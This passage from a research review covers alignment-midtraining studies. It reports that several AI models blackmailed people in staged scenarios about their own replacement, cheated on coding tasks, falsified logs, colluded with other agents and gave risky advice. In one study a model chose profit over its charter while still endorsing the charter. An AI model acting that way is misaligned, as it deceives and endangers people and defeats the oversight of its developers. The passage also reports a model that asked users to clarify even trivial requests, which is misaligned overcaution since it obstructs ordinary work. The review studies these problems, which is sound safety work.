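The stress test also used an invented task that allowed more control. The model assigns crews to sea-trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by picking the cheapest crew. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow the charter, and another described dispatchers who maximize profit. The models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest.

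When the two motives pointed to different crews in the test, GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) followed the charter 90% of the time after training on the charter documents. After training on the profit documents, it chose the most profitable crew 92% of the time. The whole difference comes from the documents, and the effect is much stronger than in the cheese result.

Changing 164 of the examples, or 2%, was enough to undo the documents' effect, even though those examples contained fewer than 100,000 tokens and the documents contained 190 million. When the changed examples favored profit, the model with the charter documents followed the charter only 13% of the time. When they favored the charter, the model with the profit documents chose profit 46% of the time.

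This is roughly what the probability account of explanations would predict. When two rules both fit every example, the documents can determine which one the model learns, but once some examples fit only one rule, the documents have to compete with direct evidence. However, the model that had switched to choosing by price still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the model that followed the charter, so asking a model about its values wouldn't have revealed the difference.

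Documents were also a weak substitute for examples for teaching additional rules. The charter has seven clauses that can decide a choice, and the examples demonstrated only five of them. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked demonstrations of those two clauses with general descriptions of the same length, so some of the improvement may have come from examples inside the documents.

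### Explaining away bad examples

Documents might also help a model learn less from examples a developer knows are bad. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added a new token to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on documents about its meaning. In these documents, AI systems sometimes behave unsafely in a quarantine context marked by the token. Commentary attributes the behavior to that context and describes the same systems as behaving well elsewhere. In one document, an assistant plays down the signs of a possible heart attack, and a researcher notes that the assistant would normally recommend emergency care.

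The researchers then trained the model to give risky medical, financial and sporting advice with the token in the system prompt, and removed the token for the tests. A 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that had trained on a mixture of such documents gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but no documents. Its average score on six broader tests of misalignment was 17%, compared with 41%. The model trained on the documents still learned harmless features of the training data, such as replying in German.

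This comparison keeps the later examples and their prompts the same, so it is good evidence that earlier documents can change what a model learns from the examples. However, the effect didn't carry over consistently to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts that resembled the training prompts brought back some of the bad behavior even without the token. A simpler method, telling the model in ordinary words during training that it gives harmful advice, reduced risky advice more.

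### Claude's constitution and fictional stories

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well. The stories were meant to counteract the science fiction in Claude's pretraining data. Training on about 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misalignment on their tests. The stories weren't about blackmail, and the model's later training was the same as the baseline's.

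Unlike ordinary transcripts, stories can also give reasons by narrating how a character reaches a decision. Kutasov and colleagues wrote about 12,000 stories in which the AI deals with criticism, sets boundaries or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

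The best combination of constitutional documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate kept falling as the amount of text grew to about 350 million tokens. Most of the comparisons were with models trained without the documents, so they don't separate the effect of the reasons in the documents from the effect of the rest of the text, or of training on more text about AI.

The model learned the constitution's content less well when the researchers turned each document into a question from a user and an answer from the assistant. They think this is because a model usually learns facts from documents, while a chat full of unfamiliar claims might teach it that the assistant makes things up. On open-ended questions about values, the two formats gave much closer results.

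Experimental models that scored higher on questions about the constitution's values also had lower blackmail rates. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they think, so they hadn't fully identified with the character in the documents.

To see whether the effect would last, Kutasov and colleagues continued training several versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning aimed at avoiding harm. One had trained on constitutional documents and then on the same ordinary conversations and agent tasks as the baseline. Others had trained on the documents and then on conversations chosen to match the constitution. All the versions with documents kept their advantage over the baseline throughout the reinforcement learning.

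### OpenAI's less encouraging results

A study of smaller models gave OpenAI reason to try a different kind of document. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what the models learned about AI. Some of the training text was synthetic papers, news articles and stories in which an AI faces a dilemma and behaves well, along with its reasons for avoiding the alternative.

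When asked to choose between a good and a bad action, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time. A model whose training text included about 1% documents about good behavior chose the bad action 9% of the time. The documents used the same kinds of scenario as these questions, but the effect was about as large on other questions without matching documents, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%. After ordinary chat and safety training, with a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the model trained with the documents.

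In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested documents from the same collection on a larger and more capable model, similar to o4-mini. One version trained on 230,000 documents about good behavior (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about bad behavior, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics, coding and other problems, partly by reinforcement learning. They received no safety training, which would have made the effect of the documents harder to see.

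On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the version with documents about good behavior did best and the version with documents about bad behavior did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on questions without matching documents.

The pattern didn't hold across seven other tests of the models' replies. These included real ChatGPT conversations likely to elicit deception, questions about the model's goals and a version of the blackmail scenario. The two versions with documents scored similarly on five of the seven. Documents about good behavior led to better conduct in the blackmail scenario, but documents about bad behavior led to better results on a set of dilemmas about human well-being.

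On all seven tests, both versions did at least as well as the one without documents. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI misbehavior might make the issue more prominent to the model, whether or not the AI in the document misbehaves. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that their model with extra documents about bad behavior did better than the ordinary model after safety training.

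On tests with agents, such as impossible coding problems that check whether a model will cheat, the three versions scored about the same on average. The version with documents about good behavior did best at not colluding with other agents and not falsifying logs, but did worst on a test of checking long documents. OpenAI told its models to reason before answering in all of these tests, so this study doesn't measure direct answering either. The study also had only one training run per condition.

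### Gemini and the traits it was meant to have

In an informal 2026 research update, Google DeepMind described experiments on Gemini 3 Flash. Its researchers wrote a list of desirable traits and produced two kinds of training data. One consisted of documents, such as emails and research papers, about a Gemini model that has the traits. The other consisted of conversations in which the assistant shows them, usually by giving advice on a difficult problem.

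The tests put the models in situations unlike the training data. In one, the model played a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm a delusion. In others, the model was under pressure to break rules to reach a target, faced a threat to its autonomy, or talked with an auditor that kept changing tactics over five turns. Training on the conversations improved behavior on all of these tests, and training on the documents improved it on most, often adding to the effect of the conversations.

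It took the researchers many weeks to get positive results from the documents. Early versions of the model could name the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation, and training on documents often damaged the model's other abilities, including tool use. A model that can no longer use a tool can look safe on a test for harmful tool use, so the researchers had to check that good scores came from better behavior.

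The documents became more useful when the researchers planned each one around a trait, how it would show in the model's actions, and why those actions followed from it. A character in a document might quote the model's explanation or infer its reasons. The best list of traits also explained how to balance the traits and when not to apply them. But the researchers changed several things at once and ran few controlled comparisons, so they don't know how much including the reasons helped.

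The traits could also spread too far. In an early experiment with conversations, each example showed the assistant asking the user to clarify an unclear request. The trained model then asked for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?". An explanation of when a trait doesn't apply might prevent this, although the researchers didn't test that separately.

### Why might the results disagree?

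| Study | Documents | Later training | Results on unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A spec and its reasons | Conversations that follow the spec | Large reduction in harmful actions, mainly on one model |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories | Ordinary conversations, then reinforcement learning against harm | Less blackmail and other misbehavior |
| OpenAI | Scenarios in which an AI behaves well | Reasoning training with no safety data | No consistent gain |
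| Google DeepMind | Accounts of Gemini's traits | Conversations that show the traits | Gains on most tests |

The amount of text can't explain the disagreement by itself, because OpenAI used about eight times as many tokens as the 41 million in Li and colleagues' experiment and still found a smaller effect. Model size isn't an obvious explanation either, since the documents usually helped Gemini 3 Flash, a capable commercial model.

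The content of the documents may matter more. OpenAI's documents show many AIs choosing well and include reasons for particular choices, but they don't describe a single set of values for the model being trained. A spec or constitution ties many kinds of behavior to the same few reasons and attributes those reasons to a named character. OpenAI lists knowledge of a model's spec among the alternatives worth trying.

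The studies also differed in their later training. Li and colleagues followed their documents with conversations that demonstrated the same values, and the combination worked much better than either alone. OpenAI's models never received such conversations, so we would expect a small effect based on Li and colleagues' results. Kutasov and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, because their documents reduced blackmail when followed only by ordinary conversations. But OpenAI's documents also helped on some tests, including one for blackmail.

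A third difference is what each study compared its models with. If text about AI misbehavior makes a model more careful whatever reasons it gives, studies that compare training with and without the documents will overestimate the value of good reasons. This is a concern for the constitutional documents and the stories, but not for the cheese and crew experiments, in which documents of the same kind pushed models in different directions.

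The positive results on agents also come mostly from staged scenarios about a model's own replacement, while OpenAI's tests covered a wider range of failures. Training on documents about AI safety could help a model recognize such scenarios as tests. OpenAI raises this possibility for its own results, and it could apply to the other studies.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* offers the most direct evidence that the method of later training matters, because it varied the method while keeping the documents and crew-assignment problems the same. The charter documents raised the rate at which the model followed the charter by 34 points when later training used written examples, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. In the second case, the model usually chose the cheapest crew. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted phrases from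 the charter that it had seen only in the documents, used them to narrow its options, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.
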